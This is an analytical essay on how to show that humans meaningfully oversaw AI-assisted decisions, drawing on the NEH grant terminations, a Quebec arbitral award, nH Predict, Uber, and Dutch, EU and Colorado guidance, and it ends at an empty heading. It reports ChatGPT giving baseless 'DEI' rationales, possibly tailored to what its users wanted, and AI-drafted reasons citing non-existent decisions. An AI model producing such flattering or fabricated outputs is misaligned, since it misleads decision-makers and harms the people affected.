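Judge-first designs seem to make people follow AI less, but they have not reliably made people more accurate. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people chose replacements for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Taken together, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants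 liked the most effective designs least. Because the main comparison combined all three designs, it is only indirect evidence for judge-first designs.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, comparing those who saw AI findings at the start with those who first recorded a provisional reading of the X-ray. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This seems to reflect commitment to a recorded view as much as better judgement. The sample was small, and the readings were not part of real patients' treatment.

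In a more recent trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working on diagnostic cases. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show which order is better.

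People in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman, Cowan and Desai also recorded a view before talking to the AI, and many still reconsidered afterwards. A locked first view provides evidence of the AI's influence but does not prevent it.

Even if the judge-first procedure doesn't improve decisions on average, the 14:15 entry can help a court assess whether the caseworker had her own view. The harder problem for a court is whether staff would still record honest first views after months of doing so for a suspicious employer, and none of these experiments tested that.

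### What judge-first costs

In the X-ray study, radiologists who gave a provisional reading did not spend longer on the task. A benefits office shouldn't expect the same, because the radiologists had to examine the images either way. If the office's caseworkers currently spend one minute approving each recommendation, and a proper reading takes 12 minutes, 40 claims would go from 40 minutes to eight hours. Most of that extra time would go to the human review itself, which the office had been avoiding.

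In design workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure which approach caught more errors, but the reactions suggest that an office that imposes a judge-first rule without changing its quotas will get hurried guesses.

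Rejecting good advice is the other cost. Suppose the caseworker alone is right in 80 of 100 claims, the tool is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. In a yes-or-no decision, the expected results are:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 72 | 8 |
| Caseworker wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree on 26 claims, and the tool is right on 18 of them. If she always keeps her first view, she gets 80 claims right, ten fewer than if she had copied the tool. To beat the tool, she has to settle at least 19 of the 26 disagreements correctly. Independence can therefore lower accuracy when the tool is good, and lawmakers who require it are putting another aim ahead of expected accuracy.

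An office can limit both drawbacks by using judge-first only for refusals and other decisions that harm people, or for a random sample of claims. A random sample gives useful evidence about how caseworkers work, but files outside the sample will contain no advance view.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums and other organisations, together worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials had chosen which grants to end.

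Presidential orders had told agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" by their connection to DEI and related subjects. On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office. Neither man had previous experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

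Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet, with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No". Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

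ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum's new exhibit because the exhibit was meant to be "inclusive". It also answered "Yes" for projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany and digitise old Boston Pops concerts. For a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city governments, its explanation described the project and ended with "#DEI", without naming any connection to DEI.

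Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings in spreadsheets that had a yes-or-no column and a "DEI Rationale" column. He sent the final lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. On 1 April, McDonald wrote that grants should continue where the rationale showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an outside email address.

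#### How the court used the prompts and outputs

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete administrative record, which contained no selection criteria and no sign of ChatGPT. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, and McMahon found that it had misrepresented the first set as complete. Without the second set, McDonald's signature would have looked like evidence that he had made the decision. The Free Speech Center's case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, still says that he cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates.

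The prompt showed what DOGE was looking for. The outputs could be compared with the grant descriptions, and many of the stated reasons made no sense. McMahon also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's rationales. The government could not identify one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

Agreement with absurd outputs is much stronger evidence of nominal review than agreement with sensible ones. McMahon lists seven cancelled grants with no discernible connection to DEI. If a real reviewer had a 50% chance of catching each error independently, the chance of missing all seven would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. The 50% is invented, and someone with a very broad idea of DEI might make the same error repeatedly, but the seven cancellations still clearly point towards nominal review.

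The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were the government's own. Fox further weakened the defence by testifying that ChatGPT had correctly classified a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, because the film focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

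That testimony complicates the idea that ChatGPT made the decisions. Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to cancel grants before they used it, and Fox's keyword lists are contemporaneous evidence of his own criteria. The record lacks any judgement about the individual grants. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that the men wanted reasons to cancel and had supplied them, though nobody tested this. The outputs may have served mainly to justify a result the two men already favoured.

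Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. This slightly overstates ChatGPT's role, because the final lists also drew on NEH staff's ratings. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that officials had classified as DEI and ended for that reason alone, and she found that they had singled out other grants because they dated from the Biden administration.

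#### What the ruling decided

McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on 7 May 2026 without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts. She held that the terminations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. The ruling was open to appeal, and as a trial court's decision it does not bind other judges.

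None of these grounds is a general rule that a human must judge each case independently. If Fox had read every application closely and cancelled the same grants for their viewpoint, the free speech violation would have remained. The law firm Sidley reads the case more broadly. In *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense*, it advises companies that superficial human involvement may give them only limited protection and treats the lack of even one recorded disagreement as a red flag. That is sensible advice about evidence, but the court discussed review mainly to answer the attempt to blame ChatGPT.

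McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon gave this testimony no weight against his own email and noted that he couldn't explain why some grants had survived. A note from March 2025 recording why he would keep or cancel a particular grant would have been better evidence of his judgement, but it would not have given him control over the result.

### Reasons drafted by AI

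When an AI tool writes the reasons for a decision, the file may contain a detailed and persuasive explanation that the decision-maker never thought through. In the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), this was evident from the explanation itself.

A care provider claimed about $1.2 million for residential placements, and an arbitrator (a private decision-maker chosen by the parties) rejected the claim as too late. According to an article on Mondaq, lawyers then discovered that his reasons cited articles and four legal decisions that did not exist. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) notes that these references were central to his reasoning. The Superior Court of Québec set his decision aside on 22 April 2026. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk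 Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

The arbitrator cannot have read the invented decisions, but their presence is weaker evidence that he lacked his own view of the claim. He might have listened to both sides, concluded that the claim was late, and then asked a tool to find support and write the reasons. But if the argument depended on the false authorities, he had not tested his own view against the actual law.

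The absence of invented citations proves much less than their presence. A tool that finds real decisions can produce sound reasons for someone who reads none of them. As tools improve, invented citations should therefore reveal delegation less often, even if delegation is no less common.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Mondaq's article says it forbids adjudicators from delegating the drafting of a decision to AI but allows research and administrative help. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* says the use of AI was not itself the issue and describes the authorities as "seemingly generated through AI". On this narrower reading, it is unclear whether an AI draft would survive if the arbitrator had checked every sentence.

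Part of the court's reasoning is specific to arbitration. The parties choose the person who will decide, and Sookman (2026) links the ruling to the principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. The court also relied on the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations. Benefit claimants don't choose their caseworkers, but the court also said that writing reasons helps to ensure an informed decision, and that applies to caseworkers too. Someone who has to explain a refusal may discover while writing that the evidence doesn't support it. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that the court was also concerned that a program's rigid logic is inconsistent with the exercise of discretion.

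There is a good argument against requiring the caseworker to write her own reasons. Officials signed reasons drafted by their staff long before AI, and Australian judges have upheld a visa decision in which the minister adopted his department's draft unchanged. The experiments on swapped photographs also suggest that a caseworker who writes her own reasons may not report what actually moved her. The better test is whether she checked the draft against the evidence and could have reached a different conclusion.

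### What draft history and text overlap can show

An investigator can compare the AI draft with the final letter:

overlap = words in the final letter taken unchanged from the draft ÷ all words in the final letter

Suppose the tool writes a 200-word letter that includes "you are not entitled to housing benefit". The caseworker reads the payslips, deletes "not", and sends the letter with no other change. Every remaining word comes from the draft, so the overlap is 100%, but she has reversed the decision. (She should also have changed the reasons.)

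High overlap has other innocent explanations. Much of a benefit letter is standard wording about the law and the right to appeal. The caseworker may have checked an accurate draft and found nothing to correct, or the tool may have repeated reasons she gave it. If she typed "Refuse: £1,950 without back pay, limit £1,800" and asked for a letter, high overlap would show that she had accepted the tool's account of her own view.

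Low overlap between the AI draft and the final text is not reliable evidence that the person formed a view of their own. The person could ask a second tool to rewrite the draft, which would change almost every sentence without adding any judgement.

The draft's history is more useful than the percentage. It should include the instruction to the tool, the time of the first draft, each saved version and the user account that made each change. If a decision-maker recorded her outcome and reasons at 14:25 and requested a draft at 14:27, this suggests that the tool wrote up a decision she had already made. If the software generated the letter automatically at 14:06 and she sent it unchanged at 14:32, the history doesn't show whether she reviewed it.

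The content of an edit matters more than its length:

| Change to the draft | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "The claimant" becomes "Mr Hale" | She, or a template, adjusted the style |
| "March income £2,150" becomes "March income £1,950, excluding back pay" | She checked the figure against the payslip |
| She deletes "Mr Hale deliberately concealed his income" | She considered that finding and did not accept it |

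Even the last two changes are direct evidence only about the sentences she changed. She might have corrected the income but accepted the tool's mistaken view of which month counted. A short note explaining why she left the main finding unchanged would help show that she had judged it herself, especially if it mentioned something that was in neither the draft nor her instruction to the tool.

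## Practical command: whether the person could have decided otherwise

In the humanities grants case, the agency's acting chairman wanted to keep some of the grants, but two DOGE employees overruled him. An official can therefore hold the office and form a view without controlling the outcome.

### Formal and working authority

Formal authority is the power a person has on paper to make a decision. It may come from a statute, a job grade, or a delegation instrument (a document in which an official passes some of her powers to others). Practical command depends on working authority, which is what the person can actually do when making the decision. A benefits officer whose delegation covers every claim lacks practical command if her screen offers only "approve".

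In its paper on human oversight, the EDPS defines an operator as a properly trained person with enough authority to override the system's decisions. It lists as separate flawed assumptions that operators have the authority to decide and that they have appropriate mechanisms to override the system. An office can have one without the other. For example, a manager may tell caseworkers to reject any recommendation they disagree with when the software has no way to do so, or the software may have a "reject" button that nobody dares to press. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises the reasons people hold back, which include fear of the consequences and deference to the system's apparent expertise.

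The EDPS paper states that it offers no legal interpretation, but the UK regulator, the ICO, applies a similar test to recruitment. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, it is critical that a person can have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

Command over one case is also different from command over the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone redesigns or retrains the system. A caseworker who can reverse any refusal may have no say over the score threshold that produces refusals. She still has practical command over each claim, but if the office says that its staff "control the system", it needs records about whoever sets the threshold.

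### Records of authority on the day

| Record | Supports practical command | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation in force that day | Covers both refusal and award | Covers only the outcome the tool recommended |
| Software permissions at that time | Her role could change the outcome | Her role was read-only, or could only confirm |
| Saved image of the screen | Shows a working option to reject or stop | Shows only "approve" and "return later" |
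| Approval rules | The same sign-off applies to agreement and departure | Only a departure needs a supervisor |
| Default setting | Nothing happens until she decides | The refusal goes out unless she objects |
| Earlier departures | The changed outcome took effect | A manager reversed it the next day |

A delegation can be valid and still leave the caseworker with only one option. Suppose she may refuse any claim, but may award no more than £150 a week without her team leader's agreement. The tool recommends refusing Mr Hale's claim, which is worth £180 a week. Her delegation lets her sign the refusal alone, but not make the award. An investigator should therefore check whether the delegation also covered the outcome she did not choose.

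Current software permissions may differ from those she had at 14:32, so the office needs a record of changes to them. Role names can also mislead, since an account labelled "reviewer" may be read-only. If the office kept the software version and settings from that time, an investigator can log in to a test copy with the same role and try to change a refusal to an award. This is better evidence than a permissions table because it also shows missing buttons and error messages.

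The screen may also offer too few outcomes. Before the office bought the tool, a caseworker could have made a partial award or asked the claimant for another payslip. If she can now only accept or reject the tool's proposed refusal, she has lost some of her command over the decision.

The default setting determines what happens if the person does nothing. If the system sends the refusal at 17:00 unless she objects, it would also have sent it while she was on holiday, so her silence is very weak evidence that she made a decision.

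The best evidence is a recent case in which someone in the same role overrode the tool, along with a payment record showing that the claimant received the money. Together they show that every step of the override worked. An absence of earlier overrides is harder to interpret, because the tool may have made no errors that needed correcting.

### What disagreement costs

Suppose that accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it requires a 12-minute form and a supervisor's signature. If the caseworker has to make a decision every two minutes, each override takes the time allotted to six decisions. She is free to disagree, but she will miss her weekly target if she does so often. In the randomised experiment on wrong AI suggestions, extra effort also discouraged corrections, even though participants had no manager counting their decisions.

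An override form can serve a legitimate purpose. An office should know why it pays out public money, and a second signature on large awards, such as those above £150 a week, can prevent fraud. But if these requirements apply only when staff disagree with the tool, they protect the tool's recommendations rather than public funds. The office could require a short reason for every decision, which would remove most of the imbalance between agreeing and disagreeing and also produce better evidence about decisions that follow the tool's advice.

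Fear of punishment, like extra work, can discourage people from overriding an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and its advisers had formal authority to change the result. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, reports that the advisers' handbook said the system recorded any change. Advisers feared punishment for errors and rarely changed the algorithm's results. One of them recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct its results "because the Ministry will check it".

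The handbook is stronger evidence than the recollection because the service issued it for everyday use. But recording changes is normal good practice, and an investigator would want that log. The log deterred corrections because staff expected to have to justify them, and apparently didn't expect to have to justify agreements. An office can reduce this effect by logging corrections and agreements in the same detail and checking a sample of each for errors.

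Evidence of these costs is usually in management files rather than the case file. The lines in this table are invented:

| Document | Suggests that disagreement is costly | Suggests that staff may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal criteria | "Agrees with the system in at least 95% of cases" | "Accuracy in a random sample of agreements and overrides" |
| Target sheet | "210 decisions a day, no exceptions" | "Time spent on overrides does not count against the target" |
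| Manager's message | "Too many overrides this week. Please follow the recommendations." | "You were right about the back pay. I've reported the fault." |
| Training material | "Override only in exceptional circumstances" | A worked example of rejecting a wrong output, with each step |

A manager's message matters only if the caseworker received it before she decided. Even then, it shows only that she was under pressure, since she may have ignored it and refused Mr Hale's claim because his income was too high. Unfavourable documents are usually more persuasive than favourable ones, because a manager has little reason to write "too many overrides" without meaning it.

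### The claims about nH Predict

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege both targets and discipline. They include the estates of several patients, and they sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 over UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the US public health insurance for older people. The dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital.

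The plaintiffs allege that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully refuse care, according to a passage quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. They also allege that the company set employees a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length projected by the tool, nH Predict, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from it even when a patient needed more care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps care providers and families plan, and that the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

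If the alleged target existed, its effect would depend on how managers applied it. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, an employee couldn't approve even one extra day without missing it. If it applied to the average of 50 such patients, she could give ten extra days to one patient or divide them among several. A target sheet would show which version applied. The lengths of the stays alone would not, because actual stays would also average close to the projections if the tool was accurate and clinicians decided freely.

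In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims, but he let the contract claims proceed. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) notes that he later confirmed these claims cover only breaches of the plan's own terms. Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians make the coverage decisions. The contract claims therefore concern who made the decisions, and showing that a prediction was accurate would not rebut them.

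On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the documents include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. Those records would be evidence of what the company intended, but appraisals and disciplinary files would be better evidence of what happened to an employee who departed from the tool's projection.

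The rulings since then have been procedural. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the magistrate judge let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had raised the filed-rate defence more than a year late. This defence generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator, and it does not address who made the decisions. The company filed its amended answer on 4 September, when no court had yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

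### A capacity check

Even an employee who can disagree without penalty needs time to find out whether she should. The gaps in a log are poor evidence of how long someone spent on one case, but a whole day's total can establish how many files she could have read:

most files she could have read = working minutes ÷ minimum minutes needed per file

Suppose the log shows that the housing caseworker made 210 decisions in a seven-hour day. That is 420 minutes, or an average of 2 minutes per decision. If reading a file takes at least 6 minutes, she could have read at most 70 files, so she made at least 140 decisions without reading the file that day. The office can't truthfully claim that she reviewed every case.

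The calculation doesn't show whether she read Mr Hale's file, which may have been one of the 70. If she read files at random, the chance that she read his was at most one in three. But she may have chosen which files to read. If 60 of the 210 decisions were refusals, she could have read each of those files properly, in 6 minutes, and spent 24 seconds on each award. The office would need evidence that she worked this way, such as log entries showing that she opened the payslips in the refused claims but not in the others.

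The result depends heavily on the estimate of 6 minutes per file. The Dutch draft suggests running through the process several times with assessors, possibly using synthetic data, to estimate how long they need. An investigator should use the shortest plausible time for each type of file, because a large number of easy cases can take less time than the average. Suppose 120 of the 210 files were renewals that take 1 minute each, and 90 were new claims that take 6. Reading everything would take 660 minutes, so it would still be impossible. But after reading all the renewals, she would have had 300 minutes left, enough for 50 new claims. She could have read 170 files, so the minimum number unread falls from 140 to 40.

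She may also have worked late, read some files the day before, or shared her account with a colleague. Checking a whole week helps show whether she read files ahead, because if she made 210 decisions every day, she had no quiet day on which to do so.

Whether she had practical command over most of the cases depends on how many her manager required her to decide. Reading 210 files at 6 minutes each takes 21 hours, so if all 210 were compulsory, she lacked practical command over most of them, whatever her permissions allowed. If the target was 60, she had time to read every file she was required to decide and chose to decide 150 more, which would be a failure to exercise judgement rather than a lack of command.

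There is no standard number of minutes that makes a review meaningful. The Dutch draft says that the right amount of time depends on the context, but that less time makes the intervention less meaningful. The EDPS lists sufficient time for review among the measures that organisations should take.

### Uber's two reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in two cases on 4 April 2023. One concerned drivers' access to data about how the company allocated trips and set pay. The other concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, and its outcome depended on the evidence of human involvement.

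Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, that employees in a specialised risk team then investigated, and that the company deactivated a driver's account only if two of them agreed. On paper, each reviewer had considerable command, because either could keep the driver on the platform by disagreeing. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted Uber's description in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

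The Court of Appeal found that a description of the process was not enough to show actual human intervention. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had, and the court concluded that their role had been little more than symbolic. Uber knew who had reviewed the accounts and what they had done, while the drivers had no way to find out, so it was reasonable to hold the lack of evidence against Uber.

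Training records would have filled the gap the court identified, but they would have shown only that the reviewers were capable of a proper investigation. Dated notes from each reviewer about these drivers would have been much stronger evidence, as would examples of flagged accounts that Uber kept open because one reviewer disagreed with the software. Requiring two reviewers adds little if the second sees the first one's conclusion and simply confirms it.

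### The Dutch regulator's guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, after consulting on a March draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the guidance, which covers people, technology, process and governance. It calls for genuine authority to override decisions, manageable workloads, documented policies, and monitoring that includes override rates. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guidance as practical help for organisations. The guidance leaves open other parts of the GDPR test, such as when an outcome counts as a "decision".

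The March draft shows how an employee can have authority and still be unable to use it. In one example, a monitoring algorithm emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change anything in the system. He has access, good judgement and possibly the right permissions. The missing record is training material that explains how to reject an output. According to the draft, training should also make assessors confident that they can reject outputs without negative consequences.

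The draft says that organisations should not punish an assessor for making a mistake when she goes against the algorithm, but adds that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for her. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the office treats wrongly overriding a recommendation the same as wrongly accepting one. If an assessor faces a warning only for wrong overrides, following the tool is always the safer choice for her. Appraisal and disciplinary files can show whether the office treats the two errors alike.

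Both regulators also warn against making the reviewer solely responsible. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A caseworker whose name is on every refusal can end up in this position if she had neither the time nor the permissions to decide otherwise.

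In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked the country's Tax Administration to assess its own claims of human involvement. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which explains the request, covers more than 100 tools that select cases such as tax returns for extra attention. The Tax Administration said people intervened in the process for more than three quarters of the tools. It said nobody did for almost 15%, and it didn't know for a small number.

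The authority replied that the Tax Administration still had to assess whether the intervention was meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. Human intervention isn't always necessary, because some selections have no significant effect on the taxpayer. But fewer than 10% of the tools had a data protection impact assessment for the process in which staff used them. Most of the tools with a claimed human role therefore lacked the document that should describe that role.

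## Power of correction: whether a wrong decision could be undone

A benefits office that gives its caseworkers too little time to decide properly may still be able to correct their mistakes. It might stop a wrong outcome before it takes effect, reverse it and its consequences afterwards, or fix the rule, data or model that caused it. An office may be able to do one of these but not the others.

Suppose the housing tool counts back pay as regular income. Mrs Reid's payslip shows £2,050, including £400 of back pay, so her regular income is £1,650, below the £1,800 limit. The tool still recommends refusal, and a caseworker approves the recommendation.

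### Three levels of correction

| Level | What the office has to do | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Withdraw the refusal before it takes effect at 17:00 | The time of the hold, who placed it, and a payment log with no interruption |
| Reversing | Award the benefit, pay the arrears, correct the income figure and tell anyone who received the wrong one | The new decision, the bank's confirmation, the old and new figures, and the messages |
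| Repairing | Make the tool exclude back pay, and recheck other claims with the same error | The fault report, the new version number, test results, and the outcome of each recheck |

Stopping a refusal overlaps with practical command when the caseworker does it herself, but sometimes another employee stops it, such as a quality checker who samples refusals every afternoon.

A letter granting Mrs Reid's claim doesn't complete the reversal, because the payment system may not act on it and other bodies may still have the wrong income figure. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an institution that corrects personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Some effects may also be permanent. If Mrs Reid's landlord has already evicted her when the back payment arrives, proof that the office restored her money doesn't show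 that it undid the harm.

An office that corrects a model needs evidence that the correction worked. Retraining can remove one error and introduce another, so engineers should run the old and new versions on past claims whose correct outcomes they know. Retraining also helps only future claimants unless the office looks for people it has already refused.

### A complete correction trail

The trail for Mrs Reid, whose claim is worth £150 a week, might run as follows:

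| Date | Event | Record | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The refusal takes effect | Decision, AI output and tool version | The office keeps only the outcome |
| 10 March | Mrs Reid complains and attaches her payslip | Complaint, attachment and time of receipt | The complaint sits in an unmonitored mailbox |
| 12 March | A new reviewer takes the case | Assignment and viewing log | The case returns to the first caseworker |
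| 24 March | The reviewer awards benefit from 3 March | New decision with reasons | The file says only "resolved" |
| 26 March | The office pays £450 in arrears and restarts payments | Bank confirmation | The award never reaches the payment system |
| 27 March | Staff correct her income and tell her landlord | Old and new figures, message sent | The next data import restores the old figure |
| 8 April | Engineers change the back-pay rule | Fault report, new version and test results | The complaints team never reports the fault |
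| 30 April | The office finishes rechecking earlier refusals | List of claims with the outcome of each | The office waits for the others to complain |
| 6 May | Mrs Reid confirms that everything is in order | Her reply | The office closes the file when it sends the letter |

The trail of records is most likely to break where one team hands a case to another. The reviewer may never learn whether the finance team paid the arrears, and the engineers may never hear about the complaint. Putting the same number on every record of a complaint makes these gaps easier to find. An auditor could then pick twenty complaints that the office upheld and check whether each one led to a bank payment and a fault report.

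Software often marks a complaint as closed when the reviewer enters a decision. If an office reports that it "corrected" 95% of upheld complaints within a month, that figure may include complaints whose claimants were still waiting for their money.

### Colorado's human review after an adverse outcome

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act makes part of this trail a legal duty for private companies by granting rights to data correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review. According to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), the Act itself requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision.

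The August draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law set out a detailed procedure:

| Point | August draft |
|---|---|
| Who reviews | Someone who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did, whenever feasible |
| Independence from management | No steering by upper management, and protection from retaliation |
| Help from AI | Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review |
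| Acknowledgement | Within 10 days of the request |
| Completed review and reply | Within 45 days of the request |
| Pause on the outcome | Where possible, until the review is finished |
| Refusing a review | The company must show with specific evidence that a review is not commercially reasonable |

The Department revised this draft before adopting the rules in November, so a company should check these proposed details against the adopted text. The October version changed the standards for reviewers, according to National Law Review (2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) says that version allowed reviewers from inside or outside the company and kept a pause, where possible, while the company corrects data. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS) reports that the adopted rules spell out when companies can decline a request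 for human review.

#### Correcting the data

In Colorado, people can correct facts about themselves, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that opinions, predictions and scores cannot be corrected. If the tool's record gave Ms Ortiz two years of sales experience instead of six, she could have that figure corrected, but she couldn't demand a higher score.

The August draft connected the two by requiring the company, if she asked for reconsideration, to repeat the decision process with the correct data and send her the result. If the employer had obtained the figure from somebody else and had no document to support it, she would not have to prove the error, because her statement that the figure was wrong would be enough.

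#### What kind of review a person gets

The August draft let the reviewer choose the type of review that could change the outcome. In one example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded rental violations, but the record omits investigations that cleared him of some. Checking the software would be pointless because it never had this information, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In another example, a tenant with a perfect record suspects that the software malfunctioned. The reviewer audits the software, and if the company can't fix it, she has to judge the tenant's evidence afresh.

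The third example involves a less demanding review. A shop's tool refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the tool worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. She doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. This review can detect a malfunction, but nobody has considered whether the customer was a good credit risk. The company should therefore record which type of review took place, and the August draft required it to include this information in its reply to the customer.

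The ban on AI help stops a reviewer from relying on a new AI summary that may repeat the original mistake. But the draft allowed a review to consist of correcting the tool and rerunning the process. If the original process was fully automated, the second decision could be too. An investigator should check whether the reviewer assessed the new result or only forwarded it.

A full reversal does not necessarily indicate "that human review was meaningful", although the draft stated that it does. A reviewer can reverse a decision carelessly, as with any override, and another might read everything and correctly confirm a refusal.

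#### Deadlines and cost

Suppose an employer rejects Ms Ortiz on 3 February and takes the full 30 days the Act allows to explain why, writing to her on 5 March. She asks for a review the same day. Under the August draft, the employer would have until 15 March to acknowledge her request and until 19 April to answer it. By then it has probably filled the job. Pausing her rejection would help only if the employer also kept the vacancy open, and the words "where possible" leave room to argue that it couldn't. A favourable review might get her considered for the next vacancy, which is a much weaker remedy than paying benefit arrears.

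The August draft listed seven factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the outcome is reversible, the value of the evidence, the company's size and capacity, the cost and feasibility, and the availability of qualified reviewers. It presumed that a review was reasonable if the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. That last ground could be circular, because a company may be confident that a review would change nothing only because it trusts the tool.

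Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. That makes it harder to predict when a company could refuse because of cost. Reviews may not take much time, though. If 20 of the 280 applicants who never got an interview asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would need ten hours.

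#### The records to keep

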